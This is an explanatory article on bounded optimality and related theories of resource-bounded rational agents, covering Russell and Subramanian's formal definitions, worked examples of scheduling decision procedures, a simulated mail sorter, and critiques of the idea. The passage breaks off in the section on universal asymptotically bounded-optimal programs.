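# Bounded optimality and mathematical theories of resource-bounded intelligence

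## What changes for a rational agent when thinking takes time?

Bounded optimality is a standard of good behaviour for machines with limited computing power. A machine meets it by running the program that performs best, on average, out of all the programs it can run. The idea belongs to a group of mathematical theories, most of them from artificial intelligence research since the 1980s, about how a decision-maker should act when working out the best action takes time and memory. The group also includes metareasoning, which concerns when to keep thinking and when to stop and act, and scaled-down variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run.

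These theories all respond to decision theory, an older theory that ignores the cost of thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would lead to paradox.

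### Agents, utilities and programs

An agent is anything that takes in information from its environment and acts on that environment. Each item of incoming information is a percept, such as a camera image or an opponent's latest move. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built their mathematical treatment of bounded optimality on these notions in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They started with what an agent does and deliberately left open whether it reasons, plans or thinks. An agent function maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, usually call this function a policy.

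We compare agents using a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function scores the whole history of the environment. The designer uses it to define the agent's task, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. An environment and a utility function together make up a task environment.

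Usually nobody knows in advance how things will turn out, so decision theory works with averages. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up:

$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ its utility. Take an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone who values money in simple proportion to its amount, that is worth −5 + 10 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value drops to zero. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising a sum of this kind. One condition is that preferences never run in a circle. Another is that mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

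The same averaging applies to whole agents. A designer who is unsure which environment $E$ the agent will meet can weight each one by its probability $p(E)$ and give an agent function $f$ the value

$$V(f) = \sum_E p(E)\, U(f, E)$$

where $U(f,E)$ is the utility of the history that results when an agent behaving as $f$ prescribes is placed in $E$. The perfectly rational agent is the one whose agent function makes $V(f)$ as large as possible.

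An agent function is an abstract table of which actions the agent takes and when. An agent program produces those actions by running on an architecture, which is a particular machine with fixed speed and memory. Every program on a given machine produces exactly one agent function, but there are many agent functions that no program on that machine can produce.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and then picks the best move is flawless as a rule for turning positions into moves. But Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, pointed out that such a search would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Under tournament rules, the program would run out of time on its first difficult move. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, an agent acts at every tick of the clock, and doing nothing while it computes counts as an action.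 The agent function this program produces is therefore to do nothing until it loses on time. The best agent function for tournament chess would play the strongest moves and never lose on time, but Russell and Subramanian maintain that no program on a standard personal computer could produce it.

### Four standards of rationality

What, then, should a designer aim for? Russell and Subramanian compare four candidates.

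Perfect rationality, the classical notion, means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what the agent has perceived. The agent need not be omniscient, because the expectation is relative to its information, but it must have its answer ready the moment the percept arrives. No physical machine can do this outside trivial environments, so a field that aims for perfect rationality has an unreachable goal. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, an interview published by the website Edge, says that we cannot maximise utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny, fully visible part of the world with known rules.

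Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began deliberating. The exhaustive chess program has this property, and so do many classical planning systems. Russell and Subramanian remark that the chess program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and that people who build working systems have therefore tended to ignore the theory and proceed by trial and error. Designers usually started from a calculatively rational design and sped it up with approximations. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such designs are a poor place to start, but they say they have not proved it.

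Metalevel rationality is the natural way to account for the time that computation takes. It means choosing the best combination of computation and action, taking that time into account. On the object level, the agent thinks about the problem, for instance by examining possible continuations of a chess game. On the metalevel, it decides which continuations are worth examining. A metalevel rational chess player would examine exactly the continuations that lead it to the best move it could find before its time ran out.

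But picking those continuations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) studied an agent that can take only a limited number of deliberation or information-gathering steps to find out what state the world is in. They showed that choosing the steps well is NP-hard even in a restricted version of the problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Russell and Subramanian grant that crude forms of metalevel control, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, help in practice, but they see no reason to think these are optimal in any sense.

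Bounded optimality means running the program that does best in the task environment among all the programs the machine can run.

When thinking takes time, the designer optimises the program rather than individual actions or computations, because the program is what the designer chooses. Perfect rationality is a condition on actions and metalevel rationality is a condition on computations, and there may be no program that satisfies either one. A bounded optimal program, however, always exists. Russell explains in the 2017 interview that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. This argument does not help find that program, and even a small computer has an astronomical number of candidates.

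### The regress

Metalevel rationality faces a regress, which is a more fundamental problem than the computation it requires. If an agent should reason about how to think about a problem because thinking uses resources, it should also reason about that reasoning, which uses resources too.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest description of the decision, $D_0$, the options are sums of money. That leaves out the effort of deciding, so a fuller description, $D_1$, adds the procedures the person might use to choose a sum. Choosing a procedure also takes effort, so $D_2$ adds ways of choosing procedures. The argument for moving from $D_0$ to $D_1$ applies again at every later step, and no step is an obvious place to stop.

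Some theorists accept the infinite tower and try to solve all of it. In 1991 Barton Lipman argued that the sequence of problems converges to a limit containing every option for acting or deliberating, and that a rational agent takes the best option in the limit. Thorstad doubts that this describes anyone's situation. Each further level takes much more work to solve than the one below and soon adds very little, so an agent short of time has good reason not to go further. The tower also may not always have a sensible solution. Thorstad cites a result of Philippe Mongin's in which a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating yields the same action whatever the state of the world, which hardly counts as deliberation.

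Engineers have mostly just cut off the regress of reasoning about reasoning. Eric Horvitz conceded in a 1987 footnote that some limit on metalevel effort would have to come from experience or rules of thumb, since otherwise the analysis would never end. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), which Horvitz co-wrote, faced the same regress and turned to fast approximate methods. This is sensible, but the agent still falls short of the standard it was meant to meet.

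Bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the agent, because the agent runs its program without first having to justify its way of thinking. The right amount of metareasoning is whatever the best program for the machine does, which might be a hundredth of a second or none at all. The designer has to find that program before the agent starts work. The designer still faces the problem of deciding how long to search, but may have more time to deal with it.

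### Where the idea came from

Simon began the modern discussion in the 1950s and coined the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. He proposed replacing the economists' perfect chooser with one whose knowledge and computing capacity are like those of real organisms. The best-known result is satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold for what is good enough, looks through the options one at a time, and takes the first that passes. In Thorstad's example, a traveller wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. The search takes little effort, but it can go wrong in a predictable way. The traveller will reject an excellent $100 room six miles out and may end up in a barely adequate one at the top of the price range.

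Satisficing describes many real decision-makers well, but Russell and Subramanian find it incomplete as a theory of design because calculating the best threshold, which is sometimes possible, leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Terminology also varies between authors. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, uses the label "bounded rationality" where Russell and Subramanian use "metalevel rationality", though it also favors bounded optimality.

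The statistician I. J. Good, who approached the problem from probability theory, observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour itself takes time and effort. Good later distinguished the ordinary principle of maximising expected utility from "type II" rationality. *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), a letter to a statistics journal, defines type II rationality as the recommendation "to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing", and cites a 1962 article on how rational a manager should be. Russell and Subramanian treat this as metalevel rationality, because Good's examples concern the right deliberation for a single decision. They allow that Good and Simon may have had the design of the whole agent in mind, which would bring both much closer to bounded optimality.

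The term "bounded optimality" entered AI through Horvitz, then a graduate student at Stanford. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls driving with Horvitz and Greg Cooper to meet Good in 1987, all three amazed that someone working decades earlier, and not on AI, had thought so much as they did. In July of that year, Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* described an automated system monitoring an intensive care patient whose breathing is getting worse. The system must estimate the probability of some condition before deciding on a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise the longer the system computes, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. The net value of the answer therefore rises, peaks and falls, and the system should stop at the peak. If the patient suddenly deteriorates, so that delay does more harm, a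 cruder but quicker method of estimation may become the better choice.

Horvitz listed bounded optimality among the properties such a system ought to have, meaning that it should select the available inference strategy with the greatest net value for the problem and resources at hand. This definition concerns the choice of strategy for a given problem, while Horvitz's later web page, *Bounded optimality*, describes the idea more broadly as optimising a system's expected utility over a whole sequence of challenges, given its hardware. In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald made the agent's program the object of optimisation, defining an agent as bounded-optimal if its program solves the constrained optimisation problem that its architecture presents. Russell and Subramanian then developed the formal theory further.

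### Computability and priors over programs

Other theorists begin from a different sort of limit, which takes some background in the theory of computation to explain. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has an endless tape of symbols and a finite table of rules that specify, for each symbol it reads, what to write, which way to move and what to do next. Given enough time, it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate that machine, so it can run any program.

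A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output for every input, however long that takes. Some functions are not computable even without a deadline. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program it might be given, whether that program will ever stop. Russell and Subramanian contrast computability with feasibility, which requires the right output at the right moment on a particular machine. Perfect chess is computable but not feasible, because finding the best move would take longer than the time limit allows.

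The remaining idea is a prior over programs. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. The hypotheses can be programs, each one a guess about the process that generates what the agent perceives. Suppose there are three programs, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first prints 0 forever, the second alternates 0 and 1, and the third prints a single 0 and then 1 forever. If the agent sees 0 followed by 1, it rules out the first program and scales up the probabilities of the other two in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.4. It therefore expects the next digit to be 0 with probability 0.6.

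In principle, the list can include every possible program, with shorter programs getting higher priors. The resulting reasoner can eventually learn any pattern a computer could generate. But no computer can fully imitate it, because some of the programs run forever without printing another digit, and there is no general way to tell which.

Theorists have taken two approaches. Russell and Subramanian start with a fixed machine and consider only the programs it can run. Marcus Hutter first defines AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power that plans its actions using a prior over all computable environments, and then reduces it to a version a computer could run.

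## What is a bounded-optimal program, and can one be built?

Russell and Subramanian precisely defined "the best program the machine can run." They then restricted the machine enough to find such a program and prove it was the best.

### The definition

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives a percept that depends on the environment's current state, and the agent's action helps determine the next state. Russell and Subramanian treat the environment as deterministic to simplify the notation, and say that none of their results depend much on this assumption.

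An architecture $M$ has a finite set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that it can run. At step $t$ the machine takes the program $l$, the agent's internal state $i_t$ (whatever the program has stored so far) and the latest percept $o_t$. It executes a limited number of instructions, then produces a new internal state and an action:

$$M(l, i_t, o_t) = (i_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Repeating this step determines what the agent does after every possible sequence of percepts. The result is an agent function, written $\mathrm{Agent}(l, M)$.

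The agent function depends on the machine as well as the program, because a program often needs more than one step to reach a decision. Suppose a program takes three steps on $M$ to work out a reply to a percept. The agent does nothing for two steps and then replies, perhaps to a situation that has already changed. On a machine three times as fast, the same program replies within a single step, so it produces a different agent function.

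The feasible set contains every agent function that some program produces on $M$:

$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f : f = \mathrm{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

Infinitely many agent functions are computable if any machine and any delay are allowed, but only finitely many are feasible on a given machine. A faster processor or more memory changes which functions are feasible but not which are computable.

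The value of a program $l$ on $M$, written $V(l, M)$, is the value of the agent function it produces there: its utility averaged over the environments the agent may meet. A bounded-optimal program is one that makes this average as large as possible:

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M)$$

Perfect rationality uses the same scoring but takes the maximum over all agent functions, feasible or not. A bounded-optimal program therefore cannot score higher than a perfectly rational agent, and any gap between them is due to the machine's limits.

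Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, so the memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, so it is bounded-optimal by definition, but Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

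The definition of bounded optimality can be used to rank programs, but not to judge whether a single action was rational. Russell argues that whether an action was rational has no answer for a machine with limited computing power, because answering would require saying what the agent should do when it cannot work out what it should do.

### Choosing from a menu of procedures

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a machine far simpler than a chess computer. The machine has a set of ready-made decision procedures, and a program is a list of procedures to run in a fixed order. Each procedure is a black box with two known numbers, the time $t$ it takes to recommend an action and its quality $q$, which is the expected utility of that action if taken at the start. Every procedure works from the same initial percept. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the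 action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

The environments are also simple. The agent faces a series of episodes, and its total utility is the sum over them. Each episode ends when the agent acts, and the environment then resets to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next, so a program that does better on a single episode does better overall.

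A 1988 paper listed on Horvitz's page *Bounded optimality* analysed decisions under urgency, a deadline and an uncertain deadline, taking the available reasoning strategies as given. Russell and Subramanian later defined three similar cases and found the best program for each. In their example, procedure $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

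With a fixed deadline, an action has the same value at any time before the deadline and no value after it. The best program is therefore the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. That is $r_2$ for a deadline at 6 seconds and $r_3$ for a deadline at 8 seconds. Running a quicker procedure first has no benefit, because no answer is needed before the deadline.

With a fixed time cost, every second of delay reduces utility by the same amount $c$, as when a taxi is waiting with the meter running. The best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest $q - ct$. If $c = 0.05$ per second, the three procedures have values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the machine should run $r_3$. Russell and Subramanian note that a constant time cost can only be an approximation over short periods, since losses cannot grow without limit when utility has a finite range.

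With a random deadline, the designer knows only the probability that time will run out by each moment. When the deadline arrives, the agent gets a signal, which Russell and Subramanian call a herald, and can respond at once with its best answer so far. They leave aside the harder case with no herald, which they compare to a researcher who keeps improving a paper without knowing when a rival will publish.

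A longer list can now be better than any single procedure, because a quick answer is useful insurance while a slower procedure runs. Suppose a program runs $m$ procedures in increasing order of quality, and the $i$th finishes at time $T_i$. Its value is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \Pr(T_i \le \text{deadline} < T_{i+1})$$

where $T_{m+1}$ is infinite. Each quality counts in proportion to the chance that the deadline falls after that procedure finishes and before the next one does.

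Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$, they finish at 2 and 7 seconds. There is a 20% chance that the deadline comes before either has finished, in which case the agent earns nothing. There is a 50% chance that it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when the agent has only the answer worth 0.2, and a 30% chance that it comes later, when the agent has the answer worth 0.5. The value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for every list in increasing order of quality gives:

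| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 5 | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 7 | 0.21 |
| $r_1, r_2$ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| $r_1, r_3$ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| $r_2, r_3$ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs tie for the highest value. Adding $r_3$ to the end of a list that already includes $r_2$ doesn't change the value, because $r_3$ would finish after the last possible deadline. Running $r_1$ before $r_2$ doesn't change it either. The agent gains an answer worth 0.2 during the five seconds in which $r_2$ is running, but gets the answer worth 0.5 two seconds later. The gain and the loss are equal because quality in this example is proportional to running time, at 0.1 per second. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3, running it first would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.30. Running a quick procedure first therefore helps when its quality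 is high for its running time.

### Finding the best sequence

With three procedures, a designer can check every list by hand, but the number of lists grows very fast as procedures are added. Russell and Subramanian first prove that some best list always has its procedures in increasing order of quality. If a worse procedure comes right after a better one, the designer can delete the worse one and lose nothing, because the machine would never use its answer and later procedures now finish sooner. That leaves one candidate for each subset of the menu, or $2^n$ candidates for $n$ procedures, which is still about a trillion when there are 40 procedures.

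Dynamic programming avoids checking them all. The method builds up solutions to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Number the procedures in increasing order of quality, and let $S(i,t)$ be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure $i$ finishing at time $t$. Then

$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\big[\,S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1-P_d(t))\,\big]$$

where $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$, and $k = 0$ stands for an empty list with quality zero. If the list before procedure $i$ ended with procedure $k$, finishing $i$ improves the agent's answer from $q_k$ to $q_i$. The improvement matters only if the deadline has not yet arrived, which has probability $1 - P_d(t)$.

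In the example, a list containing only $r_1$ is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Adding $r_2$, which then finishes at 7 seconds, contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09 and brings the total to 0.25, as in the table.

The table of stored values has a row for each of the $n$ procedures and a column for each unit of time up to $L$, the sum of their running times. Each entry takes at most $n$ comparisons, so the total work is of order $n^2L$. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, $L$ is 820 and $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million, which is trivial for a computer.

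Because of the factor $L$, measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds makes the table a thousand times larger. Rounding the times gives a faster method whose answer can be as close to the best as the designer wants. For some common deadline distributions, the running time does not depend on $L$ and is of order $n^2$ or $n^3$. For arbitrary distributions, Russell and Subramanian could not determine how hard the exact problem is. They cite John Binder's 1994 result that an algorithm needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case if it can look up the deadline probability only one moment at a time.

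The designer or the designer's computer does all of this work once, before the agent starts, so none of it counts against the agent's time.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine must route or reject each letter before the next one arrives, or it will jam, so the next arrival is the deadline. An actual sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip to read the codes. Russell and Subramanian asked whether several networks, run one after another on the same chip, would do better.

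The simulation had 40 candidate networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for $t$ seconds read the code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. A correctly sorted letter was worth 1 and a missorted one 0. Rejecting a letter took no time and had a fixed value, so the machine always had something to fall back on. Letters arrived at random, at an average rate that the researchers varied. They compared four policies:

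- the bounded-optimal sequence of networks;
- the best single network;
- the network with a running time equal to the average gap between letters, which they describe as finishing in half of all cases;
- the network with a running time that lets it finish in 90% of cases.

The bounded-optimal sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when letters arrived at about six a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence kept an advantage because it rejected fewer letters. When they arrived every one to four seconds, a few short networks did better than a single longer network.

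How well each rule of thumb worked depended on the average gap between letters. The 90% rule did badly when the gap was three seconds or less, but nearly matched the best single network when it was longer. The 50% rule matched the best single network for gaps of up to two seconds, but did far worse for gaps above five.

In a further test, the gaps varied more but still averaged 20 seconds. The sequence's performance barely changed, and its lead over the best single network grew. Russell and Subramanian conclude that an agent with limited computing power should probably have a range of default behaviours, from quick and crude to slow and careful.

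The 7% figure depends on the accuracy curve, which Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured. On that curve, a network that takes one second is right 59% of the time, one that takes two seconds 83%, and one that takes five seconds 99%. The shortest networks are therefore very accurate for their speed, so running one of them first uses little time and provides an answer if the deadline comes early. If accuracy had risen in a straight line and deadlines had been evenly spread, no sequence could have beaten the best single network, just as no list beat $r_2$ in the three-procedure example.

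### Learning the procedures

So far, the designer has known every procedure's quality in advance. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who must learn the procedures from experience. A learning algorithm uses a collection of training episodes to produce one procedure for each possible running time, along with an estimate of its quality. The designer then applies the method above to these estimates and installs the resulting sequence.

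This can go wrong in two ways. The learned procedures may be worse than the best ones possible, and the estimates of their quality may be off, which can lead the builder to choose the wrong sequence. Let $\epsilon$ be the most by which a learned procedure falls short of the best procedure with the same running time, and let $\epsilon_q$ be the largest error in an estimated quality. The theorem puts a floor under the value of the learned program $l$:

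$$V(l, M) \ge V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M) - (\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q)$$

The chance that this fails is less than $m(\delta + \delta_q)$, where $m$ is the number of procedures in the bounded-optimal program, $\delta$ is the chance that any given procedure misses its error limit, and $\delta_q$ is the chance that any given estimate does.

The proof first replaces each procedure in the best sequence with its learned version. The value of a sequence is a weighted average of qualities, so this lowers the value by at most $\epsilon$. The builder may still choose another sequence because its estimated value is higher. The estimate can be at most $\epsilon_q$ too low for the good sequence and at most $\epsilon_q$ too high for the other, so this mistake lowers the value by at most another $2\epsilon_q$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the learned program falls short by at most 0.04. If the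 bounded-optimal program has five procedures and each chance of failure is one in a thousand, this guarantee holds with probability above 99%.

The theorem makes no assumption about the form of the right decision rule, but it requires the procedures to come from a class that an algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of examples. Researchers had shown this only for some classes. The builder must also know the running times and the deadline distribution. Russell and Subramanian offer the theorem mainly to illustrate how learning could converge on a bounded-optimal program.

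### How much depends on the designer

A proof of bounded optimality applies to a particular machine, utility function and set of environments, all of which the designer supplies. Changing any of them can change which program is best.

Which program is best depends on the machine's speed. If the three procedures ran at half speed, with the deadline still falling between 0 and 10 seconds, only $r_1$ could finish in time, and running it would give the highest possible value, 0.12. At the original speed, the program that runs only $r_2$ is one of the best. At double speed, the program that runs only $r_3$ is one of the best, with a value of 0.455. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best program for one machine will still be the best on a faster one.

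Changing the utility function can have a similar effect. In the mail sorter, if rejecting a letter were worth 0.6, the best sequence would no longer include the one-second network, because it is right only 59% of the time.

The distribution of environments is the hardest of the three to get right. Suppose the designer expects deadlines within 10 seconds and installs $r_1$ followed by $r_2$, which is among the best programs for that case. If deadlines fall evenly between 0 and 20 seconds instead, this program earns 0.375, while $r_3$ alone would have earned 0.455. Running $r_2$ and then $r_3$ would also have earned 0.455, and that program tied for best under the designer's assumption. The designer had no reason to prefer it, because bounded optimality is defined only by performance on the assumed distribution.

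Later research on scheduling measures how much a wrong guess can worsen performance. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) studies contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance and may give nothing useful if stopped early. The black-box procedures above are similar. The scheduler runs one such algorithm repeatedly, for longer each time, and is judged by the ratio of the time available to the length of the longest finished run, where lower is better. Without information about the deadline, no schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4.

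Given a prediction of the exact deadline, a schedule can achieve a ratio of 2 when the prediction is right and still guarantee 4 when it is wrong. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can push the ratio back almost to 4. Such a schedule has a long run that finishes exactly at the predicted time, so an interruption just before then wastes the run. Russell and Subramanian's fixed-deadline program has the same weakness. For a deadline at 7 seconds, the best choice is $r_3$, which earns nothing if the deadline comes at 6.9 seconds.

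A prediction in the form of a probability distribution can be safer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a schedule that achieves an average ratio of about 2.77 or better if the distribution is right, and still guarantees a ratio of 4 in every case. They also prove that, for the distribution that is hardest to schedule for, performance gets worse only gradually as the true distribution moves away from the predicted one. This result offers limited reassurance because the proof covers only small errors, and because every schedule with the guarantee of 4 does equally well on that distribution, so tuning the schedule to the prediction brings no gain that an error could remove.

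The simple machine leaves out other things that matter in practice. Because the procedures are black boxes, none can use the work of those before it. Their qualities are averages, so the mail sorter cannot stop early when a postcode is easy to read or switch to the slower network when one is smudged. The proofs show that a sequence is the best of all sequences, which are the only programs this machine can run. On the same chip, an ordinary program that checked the first network's confidence might do better.

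The assumption that episodes are independent rules out any task in which one decision affects the next. A mail sorter that fell behind and built up a queue would violate it, and so would a sorter that used each letter to learn how to read the next. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that an agent's learning may change the episodes it later encounters, and that little was known about such cases.

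### Who solves the design problem?

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, raises two objections to bounded optimality as a practical goal. First, the designer must decide which problems the agent should expect, and there is no obvious way to do this. Second, even with a list of expected problems, finding the best program will usually be intractable. Das concludes that bounded optimality moves the burden of being rational from the agent to the designer.

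Das illustrates the point with Mary, who sees 100 examples, one at a time. Each is a list of numbers from which she must predict whether the answer is 0 or 1, and she earns a point when she is right. A full Bayesian calculation would take far too long. Many standard learning algorithms could make these predictions, but none is clearly the best across subject areas, and according to Das this is true even if we specify Mary's computing resources exactly.

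A further difficulty is that the best program for several jobs may be worse at each one than a specialised program would be. This could happen with an agent that must hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets on one machine. Das still thinks bounded optimality is the right goal, because a designer should use whichever program does better with the same resources and the same beliefs about the future. Where those beliefs are doubtful, Das suggests testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible and settling for the best program known.

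*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) states the objection about intractability mathematically. It examines resource rationality, which uses bounded optimality to explain human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. Supporters of resource rationality often suggest that people need not search for good ways of thinking, because evolution has already found them. Rich and colleagues ask how hard it would be for evolution to find them. Given a set of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a measure of the resources used by each possible way of choosing actions, the task is to find a way whose average score is high enough and whose resource use is low enough.

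Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. Any fast method that always solved it could also be used to solve a puzzle known to be hard, in which you pick three-item sets from a collection so that every item appears in exactly one of the chosen sets. The proof also covers thresholds below the optimum, so the problem remains hard even if a good enough answer is acceptable. They argue that evolution's random variation does not avoid the difficulty, because random search faces the same limits.

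By contrast, they show that a classically rational agent is easy to produce. A short program can try every action in every situation and pick the best, but it would take far too long to run. Either the agent must do the difficult computation while it decides, or the process that designs the agent must do it beforehand.

This is consistent with the efficient method for the three-procedure example and the mail sorter, where the procedures and their measured qualities are given and only the choice and order remain. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and the problems designers or evolution face may be easier. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world must be "friendly" in some such way, but they say this is not yet an explanation.

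Russell and Subramanian describe the agents they have built as very simple, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with larger sets of possible programs. They would like to study procedures that can use one another's results, environments in which rewards come later, and agents that do their own learning. A learning agent may have no stable best program, and would then have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

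In 2017 Russell still recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments, solving those exactly, and then moving on to more complex ones. But he and Subramanian had suggested in 1995 that the strict definition might be too demanding to yield many general results. For more complex agents they put more hope in asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program to need a machine that is faster by a constant factor.

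## Can one program do nearly as well as any other whatever the deadline?

The tolerance for constant factors in asymptotic bounded optimality comes from the study of algorithms. Suppose one sorting method takes $100\,n\log_2 n$ steps to sort $n$ items and another takes $n^2$. The second is faster up to about 1,000 items, but at a million items the first is about 500 times faster. Giving the second method a faster machine only raises the size at which it falls behind. Computer scientists therefore care most about how running time grows and largely ignore constant multipliers. Russell and Subramanian say this tolerance makes results hold across different machines and lets researchers build on earlier results, and they wanted the same benefits for agents.

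### The definition

The definition needs some measure $n$ of how complex an environment is, such as the number of addresses a delivery robot must visit. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ gets on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. A program $l$ is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal if

$$\exists\, k, n_0 \;\; \forall\, l', n: \quad n > n_0 \;\Rightarrow\; V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

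In words, there is a speed-up $k$ and a threshold $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every complexity above $n_0$, $l$ on a machine $k$ times faster does at least as well in its worst environment as $l'$ does in its own on the original machine.

Because $k$ and $n_0$ come first in the definition, the same two numbers have to work against every rival and at every size above the threshold. A robot program would fail the test if it needed double the speed to keep up at 100 addresses, four times the speed at 200, and so on without limit. A similar definition gives the program $k$ times more memory instead of more speed.

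The comparison covers only worst cases, so a program can pass and still do worse than a rival in most environments. Russell and Subramanian also define an average-case version, which uses the expected value over a probability distribution of environments:

$$\exists\, k \;\; \forall\, l': \quad V(l, kM) \ge V(l', M)$$

This version has no threshold, because the average includes environments of every size. Russell and Subramanian work with the worst-case version and say that almost identical results hold for the average-case version. They would be happy with a program that met either definition in a nontrivial environment, unless $k$ were enormous.

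### Why the machine gets faster

In ordinary complexity theory, running a program on a machine twice as fast is equivalent to giving it twice as long, but for an agent the two are different. If a decision procedure takes 7 seconds and the deadline is at 6, a machine twice as fast finishes in 3.5 seconds, while letting the program run longer doesn't help because the deadline has passed. Many of these programs also determine their own stopping time by weighing a better answer against the delay, so they have no fixed running time to multiply. Slowing the whole environment down by a factor of $k$ would have the same effect as using a machine $k$ times faster, but Russell and Subramanian consider that a less realistic formulation.

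Classical optimality of algorithms is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. An algorithm is classically optimal if its worst-case running time $T(n)$ is at most a constant multiple $k$ of any other algorithm's worst-case time $T'(n)$ on large enough inputs. The matching task environment gives a correct answer a positive value $u(T)$ that falls as the running time rises, and gives a wrong answer zero. On a machine $k$ times faster, the algorithm's worst-case time is $T(n)/k$, so its worst-case value is at least as high as the other algorithm's exactly when $T(n)/k \le T'(n)$, which is the classical condition. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal in the matching task environment.

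### Building a universal program

A program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for one deadline may be poor for another. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for a universal program, one that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every utility function in a family. The functions in a family must rank actions in the same order at every moment, but they can differ in how the value of acting changes with time. One might impose a deadline at 6 seconds, another a random deadline, and a third a penalty that grows with time.

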